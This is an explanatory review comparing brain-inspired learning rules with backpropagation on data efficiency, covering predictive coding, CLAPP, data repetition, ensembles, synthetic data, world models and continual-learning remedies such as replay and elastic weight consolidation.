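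In a small case with two classes, three levels and three spellings per symbol, every spelling is a pair. A class becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among three spellings, so each class has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible strings and the whole task has 4,374. The number of examples a deep network needs is roughly

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

where n_c is the number of classes. Here P* is 2 × 3³ = 54, or about 1.2% of the possible strings. (The formula is most accurate for large m, so 54 is only a rough figure.) With eight classes and eight spellings, the network needs about 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million. A fourth level raises that to about 33,000, while the number of possible strings rises to 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

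The network needs so few examples because two spellings of the same symbol occur equally often in any given class. Once it has enough examples to distinguish this pattern from chance, it learns to treat the two spellings as interchangeable. Each extra level weakens the link between a spelling and the class, which multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that a network with only one hidden layer needs to be trained on a sizeable fraction of all possible strings, and so does a deep network whose hidden features hardly change during training. A learning rule that can't train hidden layers properly should therefore do very badly, which makes this task a good test of credit assignment.

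### Local rules on the artificial task

In *Self-supervised local learning rules learn the hidden hierarchical structure of high-dimensional data*, Delrocq, Zihan and colleagues (2026) tested two families of local rules on the Random Hierarchy Model. One family sends feedback directly from the output to the hidden layers, as direct feedback alignment does, and every rule in it failed.

The researchers traced the failure to a part of backpropagation they call masking. Many networks use units that are inactive when their total input is negative, and backpropagation sends no error back through an inactive unit. In the earlier example, a unit feeds two later ones through weights of 0.5 and −1, and their errors are 0.4 and 0.1. The early unit's own error is 0.1 if both later units are active, 0.2 if only the first is, and −0.1 if only the second is. The correct change can therefore reverse direction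 depending on which later units are active. Direct feedback skips those later units, so for a given output error it changes the early unit in the same direction in all three cases.

A learning rule that approximates backpropagation can also do worse than backpropagation, because its feedback signal can resemble the gradient on average and still leave out something the network needs in order to learn.

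The other family gives each layer its own self-supervised objective, as CLAPP does. These rules learned the task as data-efficiently as supervised backpropagation. This is some of the most direct evidence on sample efficiency for any local rule, and it implies that k is about 1.

However, the CLAPP variant received some information from the labels, through a signal for whether two strings belonged to the same class. Korchinski and colleagues point out that every possible string was legal and equally likely in this version of the task, so the strings alone contained no patterns from which to learn the spellings. The number of examples CLAPP needed grew as m^L, as it does for supervised learning.

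Their own experiments separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the objective more clearly. When they stopped errors from passing between the modules of a network that predicts its own internal summaries, the number of examples needed still followed the same formula. The reduction in examples compared with predicting visible tokens therefore came from the objective, and local training preserved that reduction without adding to it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the original CLAPP, without the class signal, achieves the same reduction.

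Training layers separately also has theoretical support. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep network can learn this kind of task one layer at a time, provided the intermediate layers receive a clean enough signal from the labels. This makes it more plausible that a local rule could learn from as few examples as backpropagation, but not that it would need fewer.

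### Parity on photographs

Wu and colleagues presented CLAPP++, an improved version of CLAPP, at ICML 2026. Its main change is to let the connections that make predictions within a layer vary with position in the image. The best version also uses feedback from the top layer. The researchers trained a convolutional network without labels, froze it, then trained a simple classifier on its features. For the baseline, they trained the same network on the same objective but backpropagated the last layer's loss through every layer.

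| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, same objective | 80.5% | 80.4% | 37.6% |
| CLAPP++ | 80.5% | 78.7% | 36.6% |
| CLAPP++, best version | 81.2% | 79.6% | 37.8% |

The best version was 0.7 points ahead on CIFAR-10, 0.7 points behind on STL-10 and about level on Tiny ImageNet. Both rules used the same images, so k is again close to 1, at least with the full datasets. Wu and colleagues note that a newer network design would probably have strengthened the baseline.

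The same project shows how much a rule's performance depends on adapting it to the task. The researchers also applied simple versions of direct feedback alignment and predictive coding to the same objective, and these reached only 52% and 37% on STL-10. They call these implementations naive, so the scores are weak evidence about what either rule could do after careful tuning.

Newer results also suggest that the alternatives match backpropagation at best. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) concludes that layer-by-layer training can compete with backpropagation in self-supervised learning if the layers are wide enough. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) describes an automated search for better learning rules. The researchers ran the search on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and tested the resulting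 rules on digits from 5 to 9. The average loss was 17.1, compared with 5.5 for backpropagation and 22.5 for a network whose first two layers never learned. Relative to that network, the discovered rules reduced the loss by about a third as much as backpropagation did.

Reward-based rules can need far more training than backpropagation. In *Curriculum Design for Scalable Biologically Plausible Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte trained a nine-layer network on downsized ImageNet images with BrainProp, a three-factor rule. They introduced the categories gradually, which helped both BrainProp and backpropagation. BrainProp reached 30.2% accuracy after 478 passes through the data, while backpropagation reached 43.4% after 83.

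Much of that gap comes from the feedback each rule uses. Backpropagation uses the correct answer for every picture, while BrainProp uses only whether the network's guess was right, and with 1,000 categories most early guesses are wrong. If the network tried every answer for each picture before BrainProp changed its weights, the two rules would be mathematically equivalent.

### Correcting one prediction without spoiling another

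The best-known claim of an actual advantage comes from *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024). It proposes a principle called prospective configuration, in which the network first infers what its activity should be after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely. Predictive coding does this when its activity settles before the weights change.

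Suppose a network has learned that a boiling kettle produces steam and a whistle. One hidden unit drives both outputs, all the weights are 1, and both predictions are 1. The network then encounters a boiling kettle that has lost its whistle, so the correct outputs are 1 for steam and 0 for the whistle.

Backpropagation lowers both the weight into the hidden unit and the weight from the hidden unit to the whistle. Lowering the weight into the hidden unit also weakens the steam prediction, which was already right. In predictive coding, the hidden unit's activity first settles at 0.67, which would predict too little steam, so the rule strengthens the connection to steam and weakens the other two. The table compares single updates, with step sizes chosen to lower the whistle prediction by the same amount.

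| | Whistle | Steam |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 |
| After backpropagation (step size 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After predictive coding (step size 0.26) | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation does three times as much damage to the steam prediction and may need more examples to repair it. A rule that does less damage can therefore save data, and the inheritance argument doesn't exclude this, because the rule's update differs from the gradient. The saving should be largest when examples arrive one at a time, because in a large batch, examples of other kettles would partly cancel the unwanted change.

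Song and colleagues reported that their method learned better than backpropagation when examples were few, when examples were presented one at a time, when networks were deep, and when the environment changed. Their image tests used small networks and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. No independent group seems to have replicated the result for few examples.

The follow-up by Oliviers and colleagues isn't independent, since Rafal Bogacz worked on both papers, but its comparison is careful. They gave predictive coding and backpropagation the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order, and chose the best learning rate for each. The networks were linear, with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and either one hidden layer of 15 to 40 units or eight hidden layers, and they had to learn a single linear mapping. Predictive coding did better than backpropagation, which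 also learns gradually, but the task requires neither rule, because ordinary regression can recover such a mapping exactly from 20 independent, noise-free examples.

In another predictive coding study, *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (2022), a network still classified well after training on only 100 of 60,000 available examples. The researchers credit the part of the network that learns to generate its inputs from the top down. Learning to generate inputs is a change of objective, and backpropagation can train generative models too, so the result probably isn't evidence for the predictive coding rule.

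### Learning letters from 100 examples

*Oja's plasticity rule overcomes challenges of training neural networks under biological constraints* (Shervani-Tabar, Mirhoseini and Rosenbaum, 2025) reports better results than backpropagation when data is scarce. The task was to sort handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset into five classes after training on 20 examples of each class, presented one at a time. The network had five layers and roughly 175,000 weights.

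They designed the rule partly by hand, starting with a formula that adds up several candidate changes to each weight, including an ordinary error-driven change and Oja's rule. Seven coefficients set how much each part counts and how the feedback weights change. They then used meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusted the coefficients over many small tasks so that a fresh network would learn each task well. The resulting rule reached higher final accuracy than backpropagation, although the main text shows the margin only in a graph.

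The outer loop used data from many tasks, so the rule indirectly benefited from far more than 100 characters. Evolution might have tuned the brain's rule in a similar way. But seven numbers can't store much about the shapes of letters, so the benefit probably comes mostly from better updates.

The baseline is the weaker point of Shervani-Tabar and colleagues' comparison. They used plain backpropagation, without batches, momentum (which smooths successive updates) or normalisation (which keeps activity at a steady scale). They acknowledge that these tools work well, but left them out because the brain has no clear counterparts to them.

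Their other experiments suggest that Oja's rule has a similar effect to those tools. With 5,000 MNIST digits, adding it to backpropagation slightly lowered accuracy in a five-layer network but raised it considerably in a ten-layer one, where signals are harder to keep stable. It also helped a network with badly chosen starting weights learn. The advantage on 100 examples could well disappear against a baseline that uses the usual tools.

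### Living neurons playing Pong

Khajehnejad and colleagues compared living neurons with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms in a simplified version of the video game Pong. The neurons grew in a dish on an array of electrodes. Electrical stimulation signalled the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. When the algorithms had only as much playing time as the neurons, the neurons outperformed all three on several measures of play.

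This comparison can't isolate a learning rule, because the cultures and the algorithms also differed in their architecture, starting state and feedback, and nobody knows which rule the neurons followed. Deep reinforcement learning agents usually start from random weights and need a lot of play before they improve, so a short session can show that they start slowly, but not that the neurons would learn a harder game from less experience.

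### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet shown that a brain-inspired learning rule needs less data than well-tuned backpropagation on anything but small tasks. The positive results come from shallow networks, simple images, linear mappings and a simplified game. An advantage at scale may still exist, because hardly anyone has run the right experiment to look for one.

That experiment would plot loss against the amount of data for several model sizes. It could train transformers with 25 million, 100 million and 400 million weights on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of the same text. Both rules would use the same objective and get the same number of trials for tuning their learning rates, batch sizes and passes through the data. Backpropagation would keep its usual tools. The experiment should also test the local rule on a network design that suits it, provided it tests backpropagation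 on that design too.

A difference in loss at one data size can mislead, so k is the better result to report. For a model with 400 million weights, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that doubling the data lowers loss by 0.24 at 1 billion tokens but only 0.07 at 30 billion. A rule with a k of 2 would therefore seem to lose its advantage as the data grew, even if k stayed the same.

A comparison needs several amounts of data because quite different advantages can look the same at a single amount. The table shows three hypothetical rules, each with a k of 1.5 at 100 million tokens.

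| Advantage of the rule | k at 100 million tokens | k at 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A head start worth 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The same proportional saving at every size | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A steeper learning curve | 1.5 | 11 |

The third rule starts level with backpropagation at 10 million tokens, but the part of its loss that comes from limited data falls faster as data grows, with an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.366. Tests on only as much language as a child receives couldn't distinguish it from a rule whose advantage disappears in frontier training. Testing several model sizes matters for a similar reason. Larger models already get more from each token, so a better rule might save them less data.

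Filipovich and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but they plotted loss against compute and tested only direct feedback alignment, which was unlikely to need less data than backpropagation. They trained their models on a single pass through the text, so each point on a training curve also corresponds to a number of tokens. Someone with the original records could replot the loss against tokens.

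Predictive coding would be a better candidate, and compute isn't a serious obstacle. With 20 tuning trials for each of the nine combinations and one pass through the text, backpropagation would use about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Predictive coding with 100 settling steps would use about 67 times as much, or 4.7 × 10²¹. A hundred AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, could run both in under two days, or in about two weeks with ten passes. Predictive coding would probably use the chips less efficiently, but a large laboratory could afford the experiment even if it ran ten times slower. Getting a transformer to settle reliably is likely to be harder than finding the compute, because the largest predictive coding tests so far have used image networks.

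## How data-efficient can backpropagation be made?

A new learning rule has to beat backpropagation that has been tuned to learn from less data, and until recently few developers had a reason to tune it that way. New web text was plentiful and computing power was scarce, so it usually made sense to use each FLOP on text the model hadn't seen. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

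### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to save data is to repeat it. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which four passes over a text were nearly as good as one pass over four times as much. In the 2025 paper's own test, training on 200 billion tokens twice worked about as well as training on 400 billion once. Four passes therefore give a data gain k of about 4 and a compute multiplier c of 4, so total compute stays the same. After about 40 passes, further repetition adds very little.

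With less text, repetition can do harm, because the network starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, somewhat more than a child hears by age 13. After too many passes through this text, the models' loss on unseen text rose. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

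Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. Larger models then outperformed smaller ones again, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the ordinary recipe did with 2.09 times as much data.

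Ensembling helped further. Kim and colleagues trained several models from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each gave a k of 3.75. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is less certain than this because it is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models, made by fitting one curve to the end points of other fitted curves.

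The ensemble takes much more compute to train. By the researchers' rule of thumb, each of its five models makes 16 passes over the text. The best ordinary model had 600 million parameters, and if it made eight passes, c for the ensemble is about 23. Running five models for every answer also takes more compute, but this is largely avoidable. In another test, a single small model was trained on a mixture of the real data and text generated by an ensemble of eight small models. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

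The same paper reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency on mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat a single model trained on all 73 billion. However, the single model used the dataset's original training settings. When training on 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so better settings might have helped the larger run as well.

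### A contest to learn from 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to get the lowest loss on unseen text after training on 100 million tokens of web text. Unlike BabyLM, it has no limit on passes, and its tracks differ in how much compute they allow. These were the records in early May 2026:

| Track | Training time on eight H100 chips | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 14.7 minutes | 3.332 |
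| One hour | 59 minutes | 3.195 |
| Two hours | 118 minutes | 3.144 |
| Nearly unlimited | Equivalent to 272 hours | 3.001 |

In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a project by the contest's organisers, reported a loss of 2.987 after 960 passes. By the contest's measure, k was about 12.9, so the standard baseline would have needed about 1.3 billion tokens to do as well.

The method gets many models from each training run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate and saving a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Each new copy also learns to imitate the previous copy's predictions. The final prediction is a weighted average of the copies' predictions, with the weights chosen using a small set of text kept out of training. This method took about 56 passes over the training data to match eight separately trained models that took 256 passes in total.

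The 272-hour record took about 33,000 times as long as one pass of the standard baseline, which Q Labs puts at 30 seconds on an eight-chip machine. That record had nearly the same loss as a version of q0 with a k of about 12.

### Making more text from the same text

Another option is to have a model write variations on its own training data. Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a corpus, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They trained a model to write the second document from the first, then had it write new documents based on ones drawn at random from the corpus. Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay about espresso machines. They then trained a new 3-billion-parameter model on the real and synthetic documents together.

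| Training data, with 200 billion tokens read in total | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, repeated | 47.7% |
| The same 10 billion, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens | 50.0% |
| 200 billion different real tokens | 53.2% |

The synthetic text gave 42% of the improvement from having 20 times as much real data. In a run five times larger, it gave 48% of the improvement from having about ten times as much. Yang and colleagues note that test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. On that assumption, these results correspond to a k of roughly 3 to 3.5.

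The comparison holds the length of the final training run fixed but leaves out the compute needed to make the synthetic text. The model that writes this text must first train on the real documents. If that run is as long as the final one, total compute roughly doubles. Synthetic documents also contained factual errors more often (15% in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one) than real documents (2%).

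Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to a weakness of transformers. After training on "A is B", a transformer often fails to infer "B is A", and it can similarly miss connections between documents. A better architecture might find those connections without synthetic text.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that training on paraphrased text works better than repeating the original text for small models with little data, but repetition works better for larger models with more data.

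### A head start from cellular automata

Synthetic data can be something other than language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on moving patterns in a 12-by-12 grid. Each cell has one of ten values, and at every step a small random network sets its next value based on its neighbours' values. Each sequence uses a different network, so a model must work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. The researchers hoped this would teach a general skill that models also need for language.

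After training on 164 million tokens of patterns generated by automata, models learned ordinary text 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, and their final perplexity was 4% to 6% lower. The patterns also worked better as a first stage of training than 1.6 billion tokens of real text. If this holds up, the method saves both data and compute.

The benefit of training on automata before text has not held up well. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of the experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then changed the scale of the model's random initial token embeddings, which improved the text-only model by 9% and eliminated the advantage of training on automata first. With total compute held equal, training on automata never beat using that compute on text, even when the text was the same 100 million tokens repeated.

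Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when they added training on automata to the normal training budget and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. The benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. Training on artificial data first may therefore help a learner with as little text as a child, but probably not a frontier model. Their largest model had under a billion parameters, while Lee and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion, so larger models might still benefit.

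### Predicting summaries instead of tokens

Changing what a network predicts could save far more data, at least in theory. To learn the hidden structure of the artificial languages that Korchinski and colleagues studied, a network that predicts tokens needs about v·m^(L+1) examples, where v is the number of symbols at each level, m is the number of ways each can expand, and L is the number of levels. A network that predicts its own internal summaries, known as latents, needs about v·m³. With 16 symbols and eight expansions each, the formulas give:

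| Levels | Examples needed to learn from tokens | Examples needed to learn from latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66,000 | 8,200 |
| 4 | 520,000 | 8,200 |
| 5 | 4.2 million | 8,200 |
| 6 | 34 million | 8,200 |

These figures leave out constants and slowly growing logarithmic terms, so the way they grow is more reliable than the exact numbers.

As in the classification task, each expansion rule between a phrase and the prediction target multiplies the number of examples needed by m. A token predictor has to connect large phrases to single tokens many levels below. A latent predictor that has learned to recognise small phrases can treat each as a single symbol and predict its neighbours at the same level, so the next level up is no harder to learn.

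A method called data2vec already works this way. One copy of the network receives an input with some tokens hidden and predicts the internal activity of a second copy that receives the full input. The second copy's weights slowly follow the first's. In tests on four-level languages, the number of examples data2vec needed grew roughly as m^2.8, close to the predicted m³. For a transformer of the same size that predicted the hidden tokens themselves, the number grew much faster, as m⁵.

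Both networks learned by backpropagation. The second copy adds a forward pass, which raises compute per token from 6 FLOP per weight to 8, so c is only about 1.3. Latent prediction therefore saves a lot of compute as well as data on these languages.

Real languages are more complicated than the theory assumes. In the theory, every sentence has the same tree structure, no rule can contain itself, and each phrase has only one possible meaning. Korchinski and colleagues propose training data2vec and a next-token predictor on increasing amounts of real text. They expect a large difference between the two with little data and almost none with a lot. That experiment would be a better test of whether children need a special learning rule than most comparisons of learning rules, because it could show how much of the gap comes from the training objective.

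### Practising in imagination

An agent that learns by acting can also learn from less data by using a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next. EfficientZero V2 learns one for each Atari game. Before each move, it uses the model to predict the results of several possible actions, devoting most of its computation to the promising ones. It also reprocesses old experience with its latest model to learn more from it.

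The LessWrong post describes the agent's results on 26 games, with about two hours of play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1, the agent's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score on 15 games, some by enormous margins, and failed badly on others.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
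| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The agent does best in games that reward quick reactions. It does worst where players have to explore a maze or wait a long time for a reward, and a world model can't help much with rewards the agent has never found. Experiments by Dubey and colleagues showed that people bring useful expectations to these games. One commenter on the post cites a system that has built-in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, and learns similar games almost as quickly as people do.

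Dreamer 4 takes the idea further. It learned a model of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then improved by trial and error only inside that model. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions, without practising in the real game. The post reports that it clearly beat earlier methods that had used 100 times as much data. The model still learned most of what actions do when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the player's key presses and mouse movements.

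But a world model doesn't guarantee human-like efficiency. Waymo and Tesla both train their driving systems inside learned simulators, and still rely on far more driving than any person does.

Byrnes would count imagined games as experience when comparing AI with people. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games and could have imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million essential to understanding how it learns. But he accepts that imagined practice is valuable when real data is scarce.

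One commenter suggested that brains run fast, unconscious simulations, an idea Byrnes doesn't find plausible. The commenter also noted that people plan in large steps such as "go to the shop" instead of individual movements, so one imagined step could cover minutes of real experience. Hippocampal replay, which the post cites, provides some evidence for unconscious rehearsal, because patterns of activity from an earlier experience recur during rest. But this replay would have to happen on a vast scale to match AlphaZero's millions of games.

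In a forecast, real games determine k and imagined games add to c. An agent that imagines 50 moves for every real one gets 100 hours of practice from two hours of play, and all of that practice requires compute. Byrnes is right that leaving the imagined hours out of comparisons with people makes the agent look more like a human learner than it is.

### Do these savings always cost compute?

The table shows the total compute each method needs to match its baseline's result with less real data. The figures are rough, and the baselines differ.

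| Method | Data gain (k) | Total compute, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the same text | About 4 | About the same |
| Synthetic documents | 3 to 3.5 | About 2 times |
| Ensemble of five regularised models | 3.75 | About 6 times |
| Slowrun's 272-hour record | About 12 | About 2,700 times |
| Cellular automata, as first reported | Up to 1.6 | About 0.6 times |
| Latent prediction, five-level artificial language | About 500 | About 1/400 |

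On real text, the larger data savings required a lot of compute. The LessWrong post predicts that this will become more common as researchers use up the easy improvements. Its main example of a method that saves both data and compute was cellular automata, but that example now looks doubtful.

The Slowrun contest provides a better example. In two months, entrants to the one-hour track cut the loss from 3.402 to 3.195, while training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. The best 15-minute run also reaches a lower loss than the original 47-minute one, so the newer methods get more out of the same text in less than a third of the time. The improvements included better shuffling, averaging weights over the course of training, and changes to the network's design.

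The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. Q Labs found that models learned more from limited data when trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, than with the widely used AdamW. An optimiser is part of the learning rule, so Muon improves that rule, but it still gets its gradients from backpropagation.

### Is a new learning rule needed?

These results weaken the argument that closing the data gap between people and AI systems requires replacing backpropagation. The 4- to 13-fold gains in data efficiency came from training choices that most developers had little reason to try while text was plentiful. The Slowrun record was still falling in June, so nobody knows where the limit is.

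They also raise the standard for brain-inspired rules. Tuned backpropagation already needs less than a fifth as much data as ordinary one-pass training, so a local rule that needed a fifth as much would not match it. Ensembles and repeated passes might help the local rule too, so the fair test is to give both rules the same techniques.

Tuned backpropagation is still far from closing the gap. At a k of 12.9, 100 million tokens are equivalent to about 1.3 billion, while frontier models train on at least 10 trillion. That 1.3 billion is also less than the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens after which in-context learning circuits formed in earlier work, although a model trained on the same text hundreds of times might form them sooner.

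A better learning rule is also still possible, given how backpropagation achieves these gains. The best Slowrun result took 960 passes over the training data and combined the predictions of many networks, whereas a child has one brain and hears most sentences once. Replay, a much larger network or a better objective could explain the difference, but so could a rule that lets the brain learn more from each sentence the first time.

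## Would brain-inspired rules let deployed systems keep learning?

A child can learn something from a sentence heard once and remember it for years, but a deployed language model usually can't, because its weights stop changing when training ends. A brain-inspired rule could still matter a great deal, even if it didn't reduce the amount of training data needed, if it made continual learning possible. In continual learning, a model retains what it learns from new experience after deployment without losing old skills.

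### How deployed models adapt now

A deployed model can still use anything in its context, the text of the current conversation or task. But keeping information there takes a lot of memory, because a transformer stores some numbers for every token to use when processing later ones. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, these numbers take about 131,000 bytes per token, so after about 120,000 tokens they fill more memory than the model's weights. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, points out in a position paper that once the context is full, the model starts over with only a summary.

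Many systems also save notes outside the model and search them later. An assistant can look up a customer's nut allergy, but storing that note doesn't make the assistant better at planning meals. For lasting improvement, developers retrain the model on newer data and release a new version. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) observes that even a chatbot updated hourly would be the same for every user at any given moment, while each person's brain learns from that person's own life.

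*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones.

### Why new learning erases old skills

Continuing to train a deployed model on whatever data it encounters tends to destroy what it has already learned. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and a network with two weights is enough to show why it happens.

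Suppose the network scores how zebra-like an animal is. It has one weight for stripes and one for hooves, and an animal's score is the sum of the weights for the features it has. Both weights start at 0. The network first trains on zebras alone, which should score 1, and both weights rise to 0.5. Then it trains on tigers alone, which should score 0 but score 0.5 because they have stripes. Tigers have no hooves, so only the stripes weight changes. It falls to 0, which corrects the score for tigers but lowers the score for zebras to 0.5.

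The network could score both animals correctly with a weight of 0 for stripes and 1 for hooves, but no tiger example penalises the damage to the zebra score. Similarly, *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* points out that larger networks that forget when trained on two tasks in sequence can typically do well on both when trained on them together.

Ordinary training avoids the problem by shuffling the data. A deployed system encounters tasks in the order they arrive, perhaps a month of tax returns followed by a month of payroll.

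### Four remedies from the brain

Behrouz and colleagues describe two stages in how the brain makes memories last. It stabilises a new memory soon after the event. Later, especially during sleep, the hippocampus, which can store some things in a single trial, replays recent patterns of activity, and the slower-learning cortex gradually takes them in. The machine version, called replay, mixes stored old examples with new ones. Suppose the trainer of the zebra network follows each tiger with one stored zebra and fully corrects the network after each example. After five replayed zebras and a final tiger, the weights are 0 and 0.98, almost the right answer. Google Research's *The sleep framework* applies the sleep analogy to language models.

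Replay needs somewhere to keep the old data and compute to train on it again. Another approach is to make a synapse stiffer the more an old skill depends on it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced in 2017, does this by adding a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of weight i after the old task, F_i measures how much the old task depended on it, and λ sets the overall stiffness. In the zebra network both weights mattered equally, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, the stripes weight settles at 0.25, which gives zebras a score of 0.75 and tigers 0.25. Changing λ only moves the error from one animal to the other, because the two errors always add up to 0.5. EWC rates each weight separately, so its penalty doesn't reflect that a larger hooves weight could make up for a smaller stripes weight. Storing a value for every pair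 of weights would solve this example, but a model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

A third remedy, inspired by neuromodulators, is to learn only when something surprising or important happens. This would prevent a lot of pointless overwriting. But a tiger with a zebra score of 0.5 is surprising, so learning would turn on for every connection and the stripes weight would fall just as before.

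The last remedy is to change very few connections, preferably ones that other skills don't use. If the network also had a unit that was active only for tigers, giving that unit a weight of −0.5 would correct the tiger score and leave the zebra score at 1. The drawback is that the correction doesn't generalize to other animals. A striped fish would still score 0.5, whereas after replay it scores 0.

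| Training | Zebra (should be 1) | Tiger (should be 0) | Striped fish (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Then tigers only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tigers with five replayed zebras | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Tigers with EWC (λ = 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tigers, changing only a tiger unit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Factories provide some of the best field evidence that continual learning can be useful. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept arriving while older ones stayed in production, and the machines generated too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. That figure combines the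 effects of better learning and less forgetting, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

### Memories that change at different speeds

The most developed attempts to bring these ideas to language models still use gradients. Behrouz and colleagues describe an ordinary transformer as having memory at two extreme speeds. Attention takes in every new token immediately, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Their design, Hope, fills in the range between with layers that update at different rates. The less often a layer updates, the longer it keeps what it learns, so a slower layer may still have information that a faster one has lost.

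Hope also contains the closest equivalent to neuromodulated gating. For each token, the network calculates a learning rate η and a retention factor α, and in simplified form its fast memory changes as

W_new = α · W_old + η · (correction)

With α at 1 and η at 0, nothing changes. A low α clears old content, and a high η writes new content. The broadcast signal M in a three-factor rule plays a similar role to η, but Hope learns how to set α and η during training.

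In one experiment, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context and translate them into English. An ordinary model managed this when it learned only one language, but when it learned one after the other, its performance dropped almost to its level from pre-training alone. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's one-language scores after learning both, and versions with fewer levels did worse.

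Behrouz and colleagues also converted Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters to the new design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort text into categories that were introduced over time, such as 77 kinds of banking query. Hope was more accurate than EWC, ordinary in-context learning and a method with an external learner on all three datasets. The results are encouraging, but the margins appear only in graphs, and learning 77 kinds of query is much simpler than learning a profession.

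### Training while reading

Tandon and colleagues use a more direct method. Their model reads about 1,000 tokens, predicting each one from those before it. It then backpropagates its errors through the last quarter of its blocks, updates some of the weights there, and continues reading. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it can retain older information only in the changed weights. Each block that learns also has a second layer that stays fixed to protect existing knowledge.

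The starting weights need special preparation. Ordinary pre-training finds weights that predict well as they are, while this method trains for weights that predict well after a few updates. In a small test without this preparation, training on the context barely helped. With it, a network with no attention did almost as well as one with full attention.

A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens, predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and read a 128,000-token context 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at remembering details, and at that length it retrieved a hidden pass-key only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. This is reasonable for a system that has to learn the gist of a job, though it would still need notes for exact details such as account numbers. Training is also 3.4 times slower at a context length of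 8,000 tokens, and pre-training mostly uses short contexts like this.

The tests stopped at 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, so they show little about whether a model could keep learning for years.

SnipVote's *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of a November paper, reports that a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights within hours on one GPU and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen problems. Smaller models reportedly broke when they edited theirs. The summaries give no figures for how much the larger model forgot.

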